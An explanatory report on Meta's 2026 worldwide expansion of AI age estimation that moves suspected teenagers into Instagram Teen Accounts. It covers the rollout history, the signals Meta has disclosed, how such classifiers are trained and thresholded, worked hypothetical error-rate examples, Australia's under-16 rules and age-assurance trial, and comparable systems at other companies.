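# Meta's Worldwide AI Age Detection and the Move of Suspected Teenagers into Teen Accounts

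## What did Meta announce in November 2026?

Meta, the US company that owns Instagram, announced on 9 November 2026 that it was extending Instagram's AI age estimation to users worldwide. It had previously run the software only in certain countries. The software estimates users' ages from the contents of their accounts to look for teenagers who registered as adults. If the estimate falls between 13 and 17, Meta moves the user into a Teen Account, which is private by default and limits who can contact the user and what the user sees.

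Meta's newsroom post, *Expanding Teen Account Protections to Teens Around the World*, described a different stage of the rollout for each app. On Instagram, Meta had started using the system on accounts around the world, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Meta’s AI age-check goes global* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera report. The Facebook rollout was still under way. It had started in the United States in May 2026, and Meta planned to add the UK and the EU in June, but press reports of the November post mention no completion date. Meta promised a similar system worldwide on Threads, its text-based social app, before the end of the year. No news report of a Threads launch had surfaced by early December, so it appears not to have launched yet. It is also unclear what kind of account flagged Threads users will get, since Daily Pioneer's *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify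 teenagers worldwide* (2026) lists Teen Accounts only on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger.

Meta also announced that parents in the United States would receive Instagram notifications during November explaining how it places teenagers in age-appropriate settings, along with a video in their feeds linking to an article by Larry Magid, an internet safety advocate. In Australia, Meta had begun using an age signal from Apple, which is an age range that the phone's app store passes to an app. Hussain (2026) reported in *Meta Expands Instagram Teen Accounts, Uses Apple's Age Range Signal* that Meta also called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same practices. Meta linked the expansion to its August 2026 settlement with US attorneys general (52 of them, by Hussain's count), in which it promised better technology for finding both teenagers and children under 13.

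### Why a typed birth date is not enough

Social media apps ask new users for their date of birth but usually don't check it. An 11-year-old has a reason to enter a false date because Meta does not allow anyone under 13 on Instagram or Facebook. A 15-year-old also has a reason, which Teen Accounts made stronger because an honest date now brings restrictions that a false one avoids. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) describes the expansion as a response to this gap, which exists in any protection that depends on users entering their correct age.

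A false birth date also continues to affect an account years after the user enters it. If a ten-year-old claims to be 13 in order to open an account, five years later the profile's birth date will indicate an age of 18, although the user is 15. The user will then have left the teenage settings three years early because of a single lie told for a different purpose.

Meta requires anyone who changes their birthday from under 18 to over 18 to verify the change with an ID or with a selfie tool from Yoti, a British digital-identity company. Hussain dates this rule from May 2026, but Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), posted on 5 May, lists it among the measures the company already had. The rule applies only when a user changes their birthday, so it misses teenagers who entered an adult date when they signed up and kept it. The AI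 system is meant to find those users.

Four terms recur in discussions of this problem, and companies and reporters often use them loosely. A shop that sells alcohol gives an everyday example of each.

- **Stated age** is the age that follows from the birth date a user typed in. In the shop, it is the customer's own claim to be eighteen.
- **Age assurance** is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from inference to documents. The shop's whole routine for deciding whom to serve is age assurance.
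- **Age estimation** is age assurance that infers a probable age from behaviour, text, images or a face, without a document. The cashier looks at the customer and guesses sixteen.
- **Age verification** is age assurance that rests on a document or record, such as a government ID. The cashier asks for a driving licence and reads the date on it.

Meta can estimate age across every account without asking users for anything, which makes a worldwide rollout feasible, but the estimates can be wrong. Verifying age with a document is more reliable, but it requires people to have one and hand it over.

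By these definitions, the system that Meta expanded in November is age estimation. So is the Yoti selfie, since software estimates age from a face without using a document. In its May post, however, Meta wrote that users who change their birthday must "verify their age using an ID or Yoti's facial age estimation tools", using "verify" for both a document check and a second estimate. When Meta makes someone verify their age, that doesn't necessarily mean anybody has looked at an ID.

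### What happens to a flagged account

The outcome depends on how old the user seems to be and, increasingly, on where the user lives.

The November announcement was about moving users whom the system estimates to be between 13 and 17 into Teen Accounts. These users keep their existing accounts and everything in them, but the stricter settings apply, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them.

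If a user seems to be under 13, Meta deactivates the account and will delete it unless the user proves their age. Meta has been searching for under-13s for longer than it has for teenagers with adult accounts, and the search for under-13s has its own tools. In May 2026, Meta said many of its AI improvements for finding under-13s were available worldwide, while others, including the scanning of photos and videos for visual signs of age, worked only in select countries. The worldwide expansion in November therefore does not mean that all of Meta's age checks now run everywhere.

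The remaining outcome is account closure under national law in countries that set a higher minimum age than Meta does, such as Australia. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms, including Instagram, Facebook and Threads, to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Meta (2026) reported in *Meta's Compliance with Australia's Social Media Ban* that by 30 June 2026 it had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it assessed as belonging to under-16s, over 500,000 of them in the run-up to the law taking effect and roughly 250,000 in the months after. Australia still has Teen Accounts, but for a narrower age group. Mediaweek's *Meta expands Teen Accounts content settings globally* (2026) reported that when Meta brought new content settings for these accounts to more countries in June 2026, the Australian version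 covered only ages 16 and 17.

So a 14-year-old who registered as a 20-year-old can expect to be moved into a Teen Account if the system finds them in Canada, and to lose their account if it finds them in Australia. A wrong estimate can also have worse consequences in Australia. In Canada, a 17-year-old whom Meta takes for 15 still gets a Teen Account, as 17-year-olds are supposed to, but needs a parent's permission to change the settings. In Australia, the same mistake can lead Meta to remove the teenager's account.

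### The rollout, 2024 to 2026

Meta has been introducing Teen Accounts and AI age detection country by country, and news reports sometimes confuse the two. Meta applies Teen Accounts to anyone whose stated age is under 18, and uses the AI to look for teenagers whose stated age is 18 or over. Teen Accounts came first and spread faster.

- **September 2024.** Meta launched Teen Accounts on Instagram. Meta's *Facebook and Messenger Teen Accounts* (2025) gives the year, and Engadget's *Meta rolls out teen accounts for Facebook and Messenger across the world*, from September 2025, puts the launch a year earlier.
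- **April 2025.** Meta began to bring Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger, starting with the United States, Canada, the UK and Australia.
- **2025.** Meta announced the AI that finds suspected teenagers with adult birthdays and put it to use on Instagram in the United States. Australia, Canada and the UK followed, and by May 2026 the system was running in all four countries.
- **25 September 2025.** Meta made Teen Accounts available worldwide on Facebook and Messenger. It had by then placed "hundreds of millions of teens" in such accounts across its apps, according to the company statement quoted in CP24's *Meta activates Facebook ‘teen accounts’ worldwide* (2025).
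- **5 May 2026.** Meta said it was extending the AI on Instagram to the 27 EU countries and Brazil, and to Facebook for the first time, in the United States. It also said that it aimed to cover Instagram globally in the course of the year.
- **9 November 2026.** Meta announced the worldwide expansion on Instagram.

Meta had named 32 countries before the worldwide expansion, counting the four original countries, the 27 EU states and Brazil, but it is not clear how many of them already had the system running. Al Jazeera's report in the Dominican Republic Post puts the number before November at "more than 20". That is consistent with 32, although "more than 30" would be a more natural way to describe it. The phrase may simply be loose. It could also be an accurate count of the countries where the system was live, with some EU states still pending. Meta wrote in May that it was expanding to these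 countries, but did not say when the system would start in each one.

If the May expansion took months to reach every country on the list, the worldwide expansion announced on 9 November may also take time, so a teenager in Kenya or Indonesia, for example, may not have noticed any change that week.

### "Millions more"

Meta's rough forecast is that the expansion will put millions more teenagers into Teen Accounts. The closest Meta has come to reporting a result is in the May post, where it wrote that the system had placed "millions of accounts" under the teenage settings in the first four countries.

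Taking both of Meta's counts at face value, the accounts that the AI had found by May 2026 come to a few per cent at most of the hundreds of millions of teenagers in Teen Accounts by September 2025. The comparison is rough, because Meta counted accounts in one case and teenagers in the other, and one teenager can hold several accounts. The great majority of users in Teen Accounts are probably there because of the birth date they gave. The AI still matters because it looks for users whom the ordinary rule misses, but we can learn almost nothing about how well the age estimation works from the headline figure for Teen Accounts.

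To judge that, one would need to know how many teenagers with adult birth dates are on Instagram, what share of them the system finds, and how many adults it has put into Teen Accounts by mistake. Press reports of the November announcement give none of these figures and no breakdown by country, and the May post gives no error rate. In November Meta spoke of success and said it was "encouraged by the results" so far, but the only result it pointed to was that more teenagers were now in the restricted accounts, which would also happen if the system flagged people far too freely.

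Meta has published totals for removed accounts in Australia, where it reports its enforcement to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, and it has promised periodic updates. The 750,000 removed accounts are those Meta assessed as belonging to under-16s, and the company did not say how many of those assessments later proved wrong.

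## How does the system decide that an account belongs to a teenager?

The software collects signals from an account, such as birthday messages from friends or the kinds of posts its owner likes. A trained model combines those signals into an estimate, which may be a probability that the owner is under 18 or a likely age range. The software then compares the estimate with a threshold, and if the estimate falls on the teenage side, Meta moves the owner into a Teen Account.

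Meta has publicly described many of the signals, piecemeal over five years, and in 2022 it explained how it trained and tested an earlier version of the model. It has disclosed less about the later steps. The May 2026 post gives neither the threshold nor the form of the estimate, so an explanation of those steps must rely partly on how such models normally work.

### Features, labels and thresholds

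This kind of model takes numbers as input, so engineers first turn an account into a list of measurements called features. One feature might be the number of days since the account opened. Others might be the share of the account's likes that go to posts popular with 15-year-olds, and a yes or no for whether any comment contains the words "happy 16th".

To train the model, the engineers also need accounts whose owners' ages they know, or think they know. Each account's age is called its label. During training, a program adjusts the weight of each feature until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If the accounts with teenage labels tend to follow the same few singers, the feature for following those singers ends up with a large weight, without anyone having to write a rule about what teenagers like.

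The easiest training label to get is a user's stated age, which is false for the teenagers Meta is trying to find. Training on stated ages can still work if most teenagers give their real birth date, because the model can then flag accounts with an adult stated age that show the same habits as those teenagers. But every 15-year-old who registered as a 20-year-old is labeled as an adult in the training data, which makes the model more likely to classify such accounts as adult.

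Meta's *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* (2021) describes two kinds of age information that the company used in training, the age users gave and the age in birthday greetings from other people, such as "Happy 21st Bday!" or "Happy Quinceañera" (the Latin American celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday). Greetings are a useful check because the friends who write them usually have no reason to keep up a false birth date.

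Once the model is trained, someone still has to choose the threshold. Suppose that the model gives each account a probability *p* that its owner is a teenager. With a low threshold, Meta would catch more teenagers but also restrict more adults. With a high one, it would leave more adults alone and more teenagers in adult accounts. A teenager whom the system treats as an adult is a missed teenager, and an adult whom it treats as a teenager is a misplaced adult. If *M* is the harm of missing a teenager and *A* is the harm of misplacing an adult, moving the account does less expected harm than leaving it alone whenever

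*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

A company that considers missing a teenager four times as harmful as wrongly restricting an adult should move accounts once *p* passes 20%. A company that considers wrongly restricting an adult four times as harmful should wait until *p* passes 80%, so two companies using the same model could restrict very different numbers of people.

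Meta has given reasons to worry about mistaking teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers. In an article about the earlier version of the model, Meta (2022) explained that a teenager mistaken for an adult can use adult features such as Facebook Dating. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses access to adult features and may also create a safety risk, since they might get around rules such as Meta's ban on adults messaging teenagers who don't follow them.

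### The adult classifier

Meta called the earlier version its adult classifier. It sorted users into those aged 18 and over and those aged 13 to 17. The engineers trained it on profile information, such as when someone created the account, and on the account's interactions with other profiles and with content. They reasoned that people of about the same age tend to respond to certain kinds of content in similar ways.

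Meta needed ages that did not come from the birth date field to test the classifier, so it used human reviewers. Staff picked out material that they considered strong evidence of age, such as birthday posts, and removed the identifying details. The reviewers then read each post and labelled it as written by an adult or a teenager. These posts made up the test set, and Meta compared the model's predictions with the reviewers' labels each time it retrained the model.

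This was a sensible way to deal with false birth dates, since a reviewer who reads "can't believe I'm 16 today" can ignore the date on the profile. But people who post about their birthdays may not be typical. A teenager trying to pass as an adult has a reason to avoid such posts, so the test set could easily have contained too few of the users who are hardest to find. Meta wrote that it had a framework to keep the test set representative of its users, but did not explain how the framework worked.

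The test may also be circular. If the model uses birthday messages as a feature and reviewers take their labels from birthday posts, the model gets credit for finding an answer already written in the account. Its accuracy could be much lower on accounts without birthday posts. Meta's 2022 list of training signals mentions profiles and interactions, and birthday posts appear only in the description of the test set, so the company may have kept them out of the training data. But its 2021 description included birthday greetings among the training signals.

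Before using the classifier in a new country, Meta checked its accuracy there, both overall and for different groups of people. One group was new users, who have not yet interacted with much content. A 14-year-old who opens an account with an adult birth date is hard to identify at first because the system has little activity to analyze.

Language was another obstacle because Meta had to hire reviewers fluent in each language. It wrote that collecting enough labels to trust a country's test set could take years. That may help explain why the system for teenagers started in four countries where most people speak English. The worldwide rollout covers far more languages, and Meta did not say in its May post whether it had a human-labelled test set for each one.

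The consequences of being flagged have changed more visibly than the method, from a request for proof of age to an automatic change in the account's settings. In *Bringing Age Verification to Facebook Dating* (2022), Meta said it would ask people to verify their age if its software suggested they were under 18 and trying to use the dating service. PhoneArena reported that in 2024 Meta was planning to use the adult classifier to apply stricter settings automatically. Meta began doing this with a US test in April 2025, which Instagram (2025) extended to three more countries that September.

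Meta has probably retrained or replaced the 2022 model, perhaps more than once. The old article is still the most detailed public description of how the company builds such a system, but it isn't evidence of how well the current one works.

### Which signals Meta has confirmed for teenagers

Behaviour is the best-documented kind of signal for users aged 13 to 17. Allison Hartnett, Meta's director of product management for youth and social impact, said in 2024 that the classifier would use which accounts a user follows and what content they regularly interact with. When the US test began in April 2025, Fortune reported a similar list from Meta that included the type of content, profile information and the account's creation date.

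In *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, Associated Press reporter Ortutay (2026) gives a longer list of clues on Instagram, including which posts people like, comment on or linger over, who their friends are, and what time of day they log in. Someone who is offline during school hours, for instance, is likely to be of school age. Some of these clues fit Meta's own references to "interactions". But Ortutay does not attribute the list to Meta or say which age group each clue is for, and log-in times appear in neither Meta's 2022 article nor its May 2026 post.

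It is less clear whether Meta uses text to identify teenagers. In a May post, Meta wrote that its AI analyses whole profiles for contextual clues, such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades, in posts, comments, bios and captions. It was extending this analysis to more parts of its apps, including Reels, Live and Facebook Groups. But the post describes this analysis in its section on finding children under 13, and the part about teenagers who list adult birth dates doesn't mention any signals.

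In November, however, Daily Pioneer described the same text clues as part of the technology Meta was expanding to find teenagers. Meta probably uses them to find both teenagers and children under 13, since software that can find "happy 11th" in a comment can also find "happy 15th", and Meta was already using birthday greetings in 2021 to estimate whether people were above or below 18. The newspaper may instead have carried the clues over from the description of under-13 detection.

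Writing style is a separate text signal because it depends on how someone writes, not on whether they mention an age. Meta was testing models for this in 2022 but has not confirmed in the later posts that it used them.

| Signal | Who disclosed it | Confirmed by Meta for ages 13 to 17? | Confirmed by Meta for under-13s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages in birthday greetings | Meta, 2021 | Yes, for estimating whether someone is above or below 18 | Yes, as "birthday celebrations" in 2026 |
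| School grades in posts, comments, bios and captions | Meta, 2026 | Not in the May post; Daily Pioneer reported it in November | Yes |
| Writing style | Meta, 2022 | Only as a test | No |
| Accounts followed and content interacted with | Meta, 2022; PhoneArena, 2024 | Yes | Unclear |
| Profile information and account creation date | Meta, 2022; Fortune, 2025 | Yes | Unclear |
| Lingering on posts and log-in times | Ortutay, 2026 | No | No |
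| Visual analysis of photos and videos | Meta, 2026 | No | Yes, in select countries |

### How much these signals can show about age

Academic research suggests that a person's writing, likes and friendships can all indicate their age, although the best-known studies are more than ten years old. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel, Pennebaker and colleagues (2009) tested software on the blogs of 19,320 people in three age groups (13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47). The software put 77.7% of them in the right group, compared with 42.7% for always guessing the largest group. One sign of a teenage blogger was leaving the apostrophe out of contractions, as in "dont" and "im".

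Those results come from an easier task than Meta's. The data contained nobody between 18 and 22, so the software never had to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, as Meta must when it decides who gets a Teen Account.

Likes can also help predict age. *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict their ages. The predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ages, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. That is a strong result for such simple data, but the typical error is still about two-thirds as large as it would be if one guessed the average age for everybody.

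A user's friendships can reveal that they are a teenager even if they never state their age. In *Profiling High-School Students with Facebook* (2013), Dey, Ding and Ross showed that an outsider could find most of the students at a chosen high school. They started with students who had registered as adults, whose friend lists were therefore easier to see, and used those lists to find classmates. Meta has much more data than the researchers did because it can see every friendship on its apps.

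Today's models are far better at reading text than the software in these studies, and Meta can combine all three kinds of signal. It is still difficult to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, because two friends in the same school year may follow the same accounts and write the same way when only one of them has turned 18. An account run by a 14-year-old should be much easier to tell from an adult's.

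### How the search for under-13s differs

Meta uses different methods to look for children under 13. Someone wrongly identified as under 13 can lose their account, so one would expect Meta to require stronger evidence than it does for moving a suspected teenager into a Teen Account. But it has not said in either of its detailed posts how the thresholds compare.

Meta also finds under-13s partly through reports from other users. In May it said that it was making reporting easier and that AI models would help its human teams review the reports, applying the same criteria each time. In Meta's own tests, this was faster and more accurate than human review alone, though the company gave no figures. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, concluded that AI would settle a significant share of reports without a person reviewing them. Under the August settlement, which deals with under-13 detection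 separately, Meta also agreed to check the ages of a removed child's friends.

The two searches can overlap. If a 12-year-old registered as a 20-year-old, a model that only separates 13-to-17-year-olds from adults might classify the child as a teenager. The child would then be placed in a Teen Account, unless the under-13 system also flagged the account. The 2022 adult classifier had no category for children under 13, which is one reason Meta needs a second method.

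### Visual analysis and "not facial recognition"

Meta announced on 5 May 2026 that it was adding visual analysis of posted photos and videos to its under-13 detection. The analysis is most useful for accounts with little text. Ortutay dates the announcement to 2025, but PPC Land covered it the day after it was made in May 2026. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* explains that the software looks for a broad age range rather than an exact age, and works on images that users have already posted.

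The original post gave "height or bone structure" as examples of what the AI looks at, and added that it "does not identify the specific person in the image". On 31 July Meta issued a correction, writing that the AI does not use biometric data or create "facial fingerprints", and that it recognises general visual patterns which suggest that someone underage is in a photo. The corrected post no longer mentions height or bone structure. Meta presented this as a clarification and did not announce any change to the software, so it may have changed only its description of the AI.

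Both versions include the sentence "this is not facial recognition". Facial recognition software identifies a person by turning measurements of their face into a string of numbers and comparing it with others on file. A match links the face to a name, or at least to another picture of the same person. Software that estimates an attribute returns a property of the person in an image, such as "probably under 13". It needs no file of known faces, and it can give the same answer for thousands of different children.

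If Meta's description is correct, its visual analysis does not identify strangers in the background of a photo. The software still analyses people's bodies if it estimates age from height or bone structure.

It also does not settle what legally counts as biometric data. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, limits the term to data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, which helps Meta. The EU's AI Act has a wider definition without that condition, and its recitals mention age as one of the categories a biometric system might sort people into. In the United States, the dispute can depend on what a company could do with the data. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that, in an Illinois woman's case against Meta over voice recordings, a federal judge found it still open to dispute whether Meta had obtained them in a way "capable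 of identifying" her. That case is not about age checks, but someone could make a similar argument about images.

Nina Kolleck, a Potsdam University professor who has written a book about teenagers and social media, warned the German broadcaster DW that Meta would have to build extensive data profiles before it could find under-13s. Her concern applies even if the software never identifies a face, because Meta already knows which account it is examining.

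An estimate of how old someone in a photo looks is also only useful if that person owns the account. A mother's account may contain hundreds of pictures of her eight-year-old and hardly any of herself. Software could look for the face that appears most often in selfies, but matching faces across pictures comes close to the facial recognition that Meta says it does not do. Without that step, Meta can tell only that the account has pictures of a child, and has to use text or behaviour to work out whether the child is the owner. Meta says it combines visual analysis with text, which is consistent with this limit, but it has not explained how it handles the accounts of parents and teachers.

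### An invented example

The following example and its probabilities are made up. A girl in Canada signs up for Instagram with a birth date that makes her 21. She is really 15. On her birthday, a friend comments "happy 15th" under one of her photos. During term she doesn't use the account between nine and three on weekdays, but in the holidays she uses it all day.

The software first collects the comment as a text signal and the gap in activity as a behaviour signal, although the claim that the system uses log-in times comes only from Ortutay's article, not from Meta. The software then turns both signals into features, and the model combines them.

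Suppose that 5% of Instagram accounts with adult birth dates belong to teenagers. Without any other evidence, the odds that one of these accounts belongs to a teenager are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose also that a "happy 15th" comment is 40 times as common on teenagers' accounts as on adults'. If an account has such a comment, the odds rise to 40 to 19, a probability of about 68%. If the account is also inactive during school hours, and such inactivity is three times as common among teenagers as among adults, the odds rise to 120 to 19, or about 86%.

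Meta would move the account into a Teen Account if the threshold were 80%, but at 90% it would wait for more evidence, such as a caption about Year 10 homework. Inactivity during school hours would by itself have raised the probability from 5% to only about 14%, because adults far outnumber teenagers in this group and many of them can't use a phone at work.

A real model would weigh hundreds or thousands of features and could not simply multiply them like this, because many overlap. A girl who follows her classmates will probably also like their posts, and counting both as independent evidence would make the model's estimate too confident.

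An adult could produce the same signals. A 34-year-old teacher is offline during lessons and posts about school, and the "happy 15th" comment under her photo may be for her son. If the software takes the comment as meant for her, she gets the same score as the girl and is moved into a Teen Account too.

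## How often is it wrong, and about whom?

Nobody outside Meta can say how often the system is wrong, because the company has not published an error rate. The teacher in the example above is an adult whom the system wrongly moved into a Teen Account. If the 15-year-old girl's score had stayed below the threshold, the system would have missed her and she would have kept her adult account.

The rate of missed teenagers is the share of teenagers with an adult birth date on their account whom the system leaves in adult accounts. The rate of misplaced adults is the share of adults whom it puts in Teen Accounts. A figure for one rate means little without the other, because Meta could cut the first to zero by moving everybody into Teen Accounts, or the second to zero by moving nobody.

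The term "false positive" also causes confusion. In tests of software that detects teenagers, it would normally mean an adult mistaken for a teenager. But Ortutay explains that in the US settlement, false positives are minors whom the software identifies as over 18, so the "U18 False Positive Rate" is the rate of missed teenagers. Meta could therefore report a low false positive rate under the settlement while still restricting many adults.

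### What Meta has disclosed

The day after Meta's May 2026 announcement, eWeek noted that the company had given no rate for either error, no breakdown by demographic group and no accuracy figures for users close to 13, 16 or 18. Meta also hadn't made clear whether a person reviews a flagged account before the company restricts it. Neither Meta's July correction to the announcement nor press reports of the November expansion supplied the missing figures.

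Meta has admitted that errors happen. When it extended its US test to the UK, Canada and Australia, it wrote in *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025) that people could change their settings "in case we make a mistake", but it did not estimate how many would need to.

Meta has published totals for the accounts it moved in the first four countries and the accounts it removed in Australia, but these totals don't show how many of its decisions were right. The only accuracy claim in Meta's May post is about the review of reports about children under 13, not the search for teenagers.

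### How many of the people moved would be adults?

A hypothetical example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose Instagram has 100 million accounts with adult birth dates and 5% of them belong to teenagers. Suppose also that the system catches 90% of these teenagers and mistakes 2% of the adults for teenagers. None of these numbers comes from Meta.

In this example, 5 million accounts belong to teenagers and 95 million to adults. The system moves 4.5 million of the teenagers and misses 500,000. It also moves 2% of the adults, or 1.9 million. About 30% of the 6.4 million people moved are therefore adults, even though each adult had only a 1 in 50 chance of being moved. The share is this high because adults outnumber teenagers 19 to 1, so even a small error rate affects many of them.

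The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Teenagers moved | Adults moved | Adults as a share of those moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 million | 1.9 million | 30% |
| Teenagers hold 1% of the accounts, not 5% | 0.9 million | 1.98 million | 69% |
| The system misjudges 0.5% of adults, not 2% | 4.5 million | 0.48 million | 10% |
| The system catches 70% of teenagers, not 90% | 3.5 million | 1.9 million | 35% |

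The share of adults among those moved depends heavily on how many teenagers there were to find. If teenagers held only 1% of the accounts, the same software would move more than two adults for every teenager. This could easily happen in a worldwide rollout, because the share of teenagers with adult birth dates probably differs from country to country. Good results in the United States would not guarantee the same in a country where few teenagers have lied about their age.

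A single accuracy figure would hide all this. In the original example, the system classifies 97.6% of accounts correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would score 95%. If teenagers held only 1% of the accounts, that software would score higher than the system, at 99% compared with 97.9%.

### The Australian trial

The most relevant independent work is a large trial of age assurance products that the Australian government funded before its under-16 law took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, ran the trial. One volume of the trial's report covers "age inference", the trial's name for estimating age from behaviour, records and context without using a face or a date of birth. Meta's system works this way, except that it also uses visual analysis.

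The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) calls age inference "viable and effective in a variety of use cases" but does not measure how often it gets people's ages wrong. The evaluators read documents from nine providers, interviewed vendors and looked at public information. They did no hands-on testing and did not check accuracy with real or synthetic data. Their criterion for accuracy was "Accuracy (as claimed)".

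The trial's main volume, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), lists among its headline findings that provider claims "have been independently validated against the project’s evaluation criteria". For age inference, however, a provider could meet those criteria on paper. John Pane, the chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about its preliminary report and press release. The group had argued that evidence in the preliminary report contradicted some of the claims made for the technology, and in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* it wrote that it felt vindicated by the final version. The evaluators' own stated limits on age inference are a good reason not to cite the trial as proof of its accuracy.

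The trial is more useful for judging which signals to trust. The evaluators considered a signal strong if the law ties it to an age. Australians must be 18 to vote, for example, so a match on the electoral roll is good evidence that someone is an adult. The evaluators were cautious about app preferences and general browsing behaviour. They reported that providers typically used content engagement and account activity only alongside other signals or as an early screen. At least one provider had rejected social media followers as too unreliable.

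Most of the signals Meta has confirmed for teenagers are of the weaker kind. But Meta has far more information about each account than a vendor with an email address and some device data, and many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Only a test could show whether they do in Meta's case.

The evaluators also warned that adolescents often have few public records, payment details or distinctive online habits, which makes it harder to tell a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old. They suggested using such estimates to trigger a further check, not to make the final decision. The lack of records is less of a problem for Meta, which may have years of a teenager's activity on file. But Meta changes the account's settings before any further check, and leaves it to the user to object afterward.

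### YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT

Other companies have built similar systems, but outsiders know more about how they work than how often they fail. In 2025, Google began using AI on YouTube to tell adults from minors by their watch histories. By February 2025, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitch were already using tools to look for users under 13, according to the Australian regulator's findings reported in eWeek. The regulator did not list Meta's apps among them.

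OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced that the company was introducing software to predict whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* then reported that some adults had been put in the restricted version. Such complaints confirm that the error occurs, but they can't be used to estimate its rate, because adults who were classified correctly have nothing to post about. Nor can they be used to estimate how many teenagers the software misses, since those teenagers have good reason to keep quiet. News coverage of any such system will therefore tend to make it look too strict, even if it misses most teenagers.

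The software may later misclassify an adult it first classified correctly. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change over time, and that an account can move to the teenage version after its owner has used the adult one. Meta has not said how often it rechecks Instagram accounts. If it does so regularly, adults could make up a growing share of the people it moves into Teen Accounts.

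In the hypothetical example, the first pass leaves 93.6 million accounts alone, and only 500,000 of them belong to teenagers. A second pass with the same error rates would move 450,000 teenagers and about 1.86 million adults, so four out of five people moved would be adults. These figures are close to a worst case, because an adult whose account had barely changed would probably get about the same score the second time. But accounts change, and the software might begin to estimate a younger age for an adult who starts teaching or has a child in school.

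Outside researchers have also asked OpenAI for better evidence. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky supported a separate experience for minors but wanted evidence that the company's safety commitments work. Even if OpenAI supplied error rates for its age prediction, they would not apply to Instagram, whose software has different signals to work with.

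### Why 17 and 18 are hard to tell apart

People's friends and taste in music don't suddenly change when they legally become adults at 18. Some events around that age, such as voting or leaving school, do separate adults from teenagers, but Meta sees them only if people post about them, and they don't all happen on the same day. A 17-year-old may already be at university, and an 18-year-old may still have a year of school left.

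Verifymy, a provider in the Australian trial, estimated ages from email domains and login patterns. The method worked well for spotting school-aged users, but results for people aged 16 to 19 often clustered near the threshold of 18. Verifymy's clients typically discarded these borderline results and asked those users for a facial age estimate. Other companies in the trial used a buffer, such as 17.5 to 18.5, and did not rely on any estimate that fell inside it. Meta has not disclosed whether it uses such a buffer.

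A simple model shows how much the cut-off matters at these ages. In it, the software estimates each user's age, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of its estimates are within two years of the truth. These figures are also made up, and real software may do better or worse. The table gives the share of people at each age whom Meta would put in Teen Accounts with two cut-offs.

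| True age | Moved if the estimate is under 18 | Moved if the estimate is under 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14½ | 96% | 99.7% |
| 16½ | 77% | 96% |
| 17½ | 60% | 89% |
| 18½ | 40% | 77% |
| 21½ | 4% | 23% |
| 25½ | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

With a cut-off of 18, the software catches nearly all 14-year-olds but misses four in ten people aged 17½. Raising the cut-off to 20 reduces the misses at 17½ to about one in ten, but also moves more than three-quarters of adults aged 18½ into Teen Accounts. No cut-off works well for both groups, so reducing both errors requires better information about each person, from stronger signals or a separate check.

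The settlement's ceilings on missed teenagers allow for this difficulty. They are 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17, according to EFF (2026), a US digital rights group. Software like that in the table could meet both ceilings with a cut-off age of 20, but not 18. Most of the adults wrongly moved into Teen Accounts would then be young adults.

The same table suggests that errors should be much rarer among 14-year-olds and 25-year-olds. So an overall error rate could be low simply because most of the people tested were far from 18. A test of only 14-year-olds and 40-year-olds, for example, would produce a low error rate but wouldn't show how often the software is wrong about people aged 17 or 18.

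### Other people whom the system may misjudge

Some errors occur because a person is close to 18, but others depend on how someone uses the app. If a person rarely posts or likes anything, the software has little evidence of their age, so its estimate stays close to the starting assumption that an account with an adult birth date probably belongs to an adult. For these accounts, the software is therefore more likely to miss a teenager than to mistake an adult for one. A 14-year-old who watches videos without commenting could be harder to detect than a classmate who posts every day, though the videos she watches may still indicate her age.

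Shared accounts pose a different problem because they may have no single correct age. In Australia, 54% of the 8-to-12-year-olds on social media were using a parent's or carer's account, according to the regulator's findings in eWeek. If a mother and her 13-year-old son both use her Instagram account, the software may correctly detect a teenager and still restrict an adult. The Australian evaluators raised the same concern about households, where a fact may be true of someone in the home but not of the user.

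The evaluators also gave reasons to expect more errors among some communities. Recent migrants may not appear consistently in the records that other Australians leave. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are often underrepresented in datasets and may share devices, which makes standard models less reliable for them. The trial found that some systems risked bias, but the evaluators tested no systems themselves, so they could not say how large the difference was. Their evidence about official records applies only partly to Instagram, while the point about shared devices applies more directly.

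Disabled users could have similar trouble. An adult with an intellectual disability might write in short, simple sentences and follow accounts that are popular with teenagers. If the model gives weight to those signals, it could mistake such adults for teenagers more often than it does other adults. This risk is plausible but has not been documented in Meta's system. Meta has not published error rates by group, which would show whether this happens or whether errors are more common for users of a particular ethnicity.

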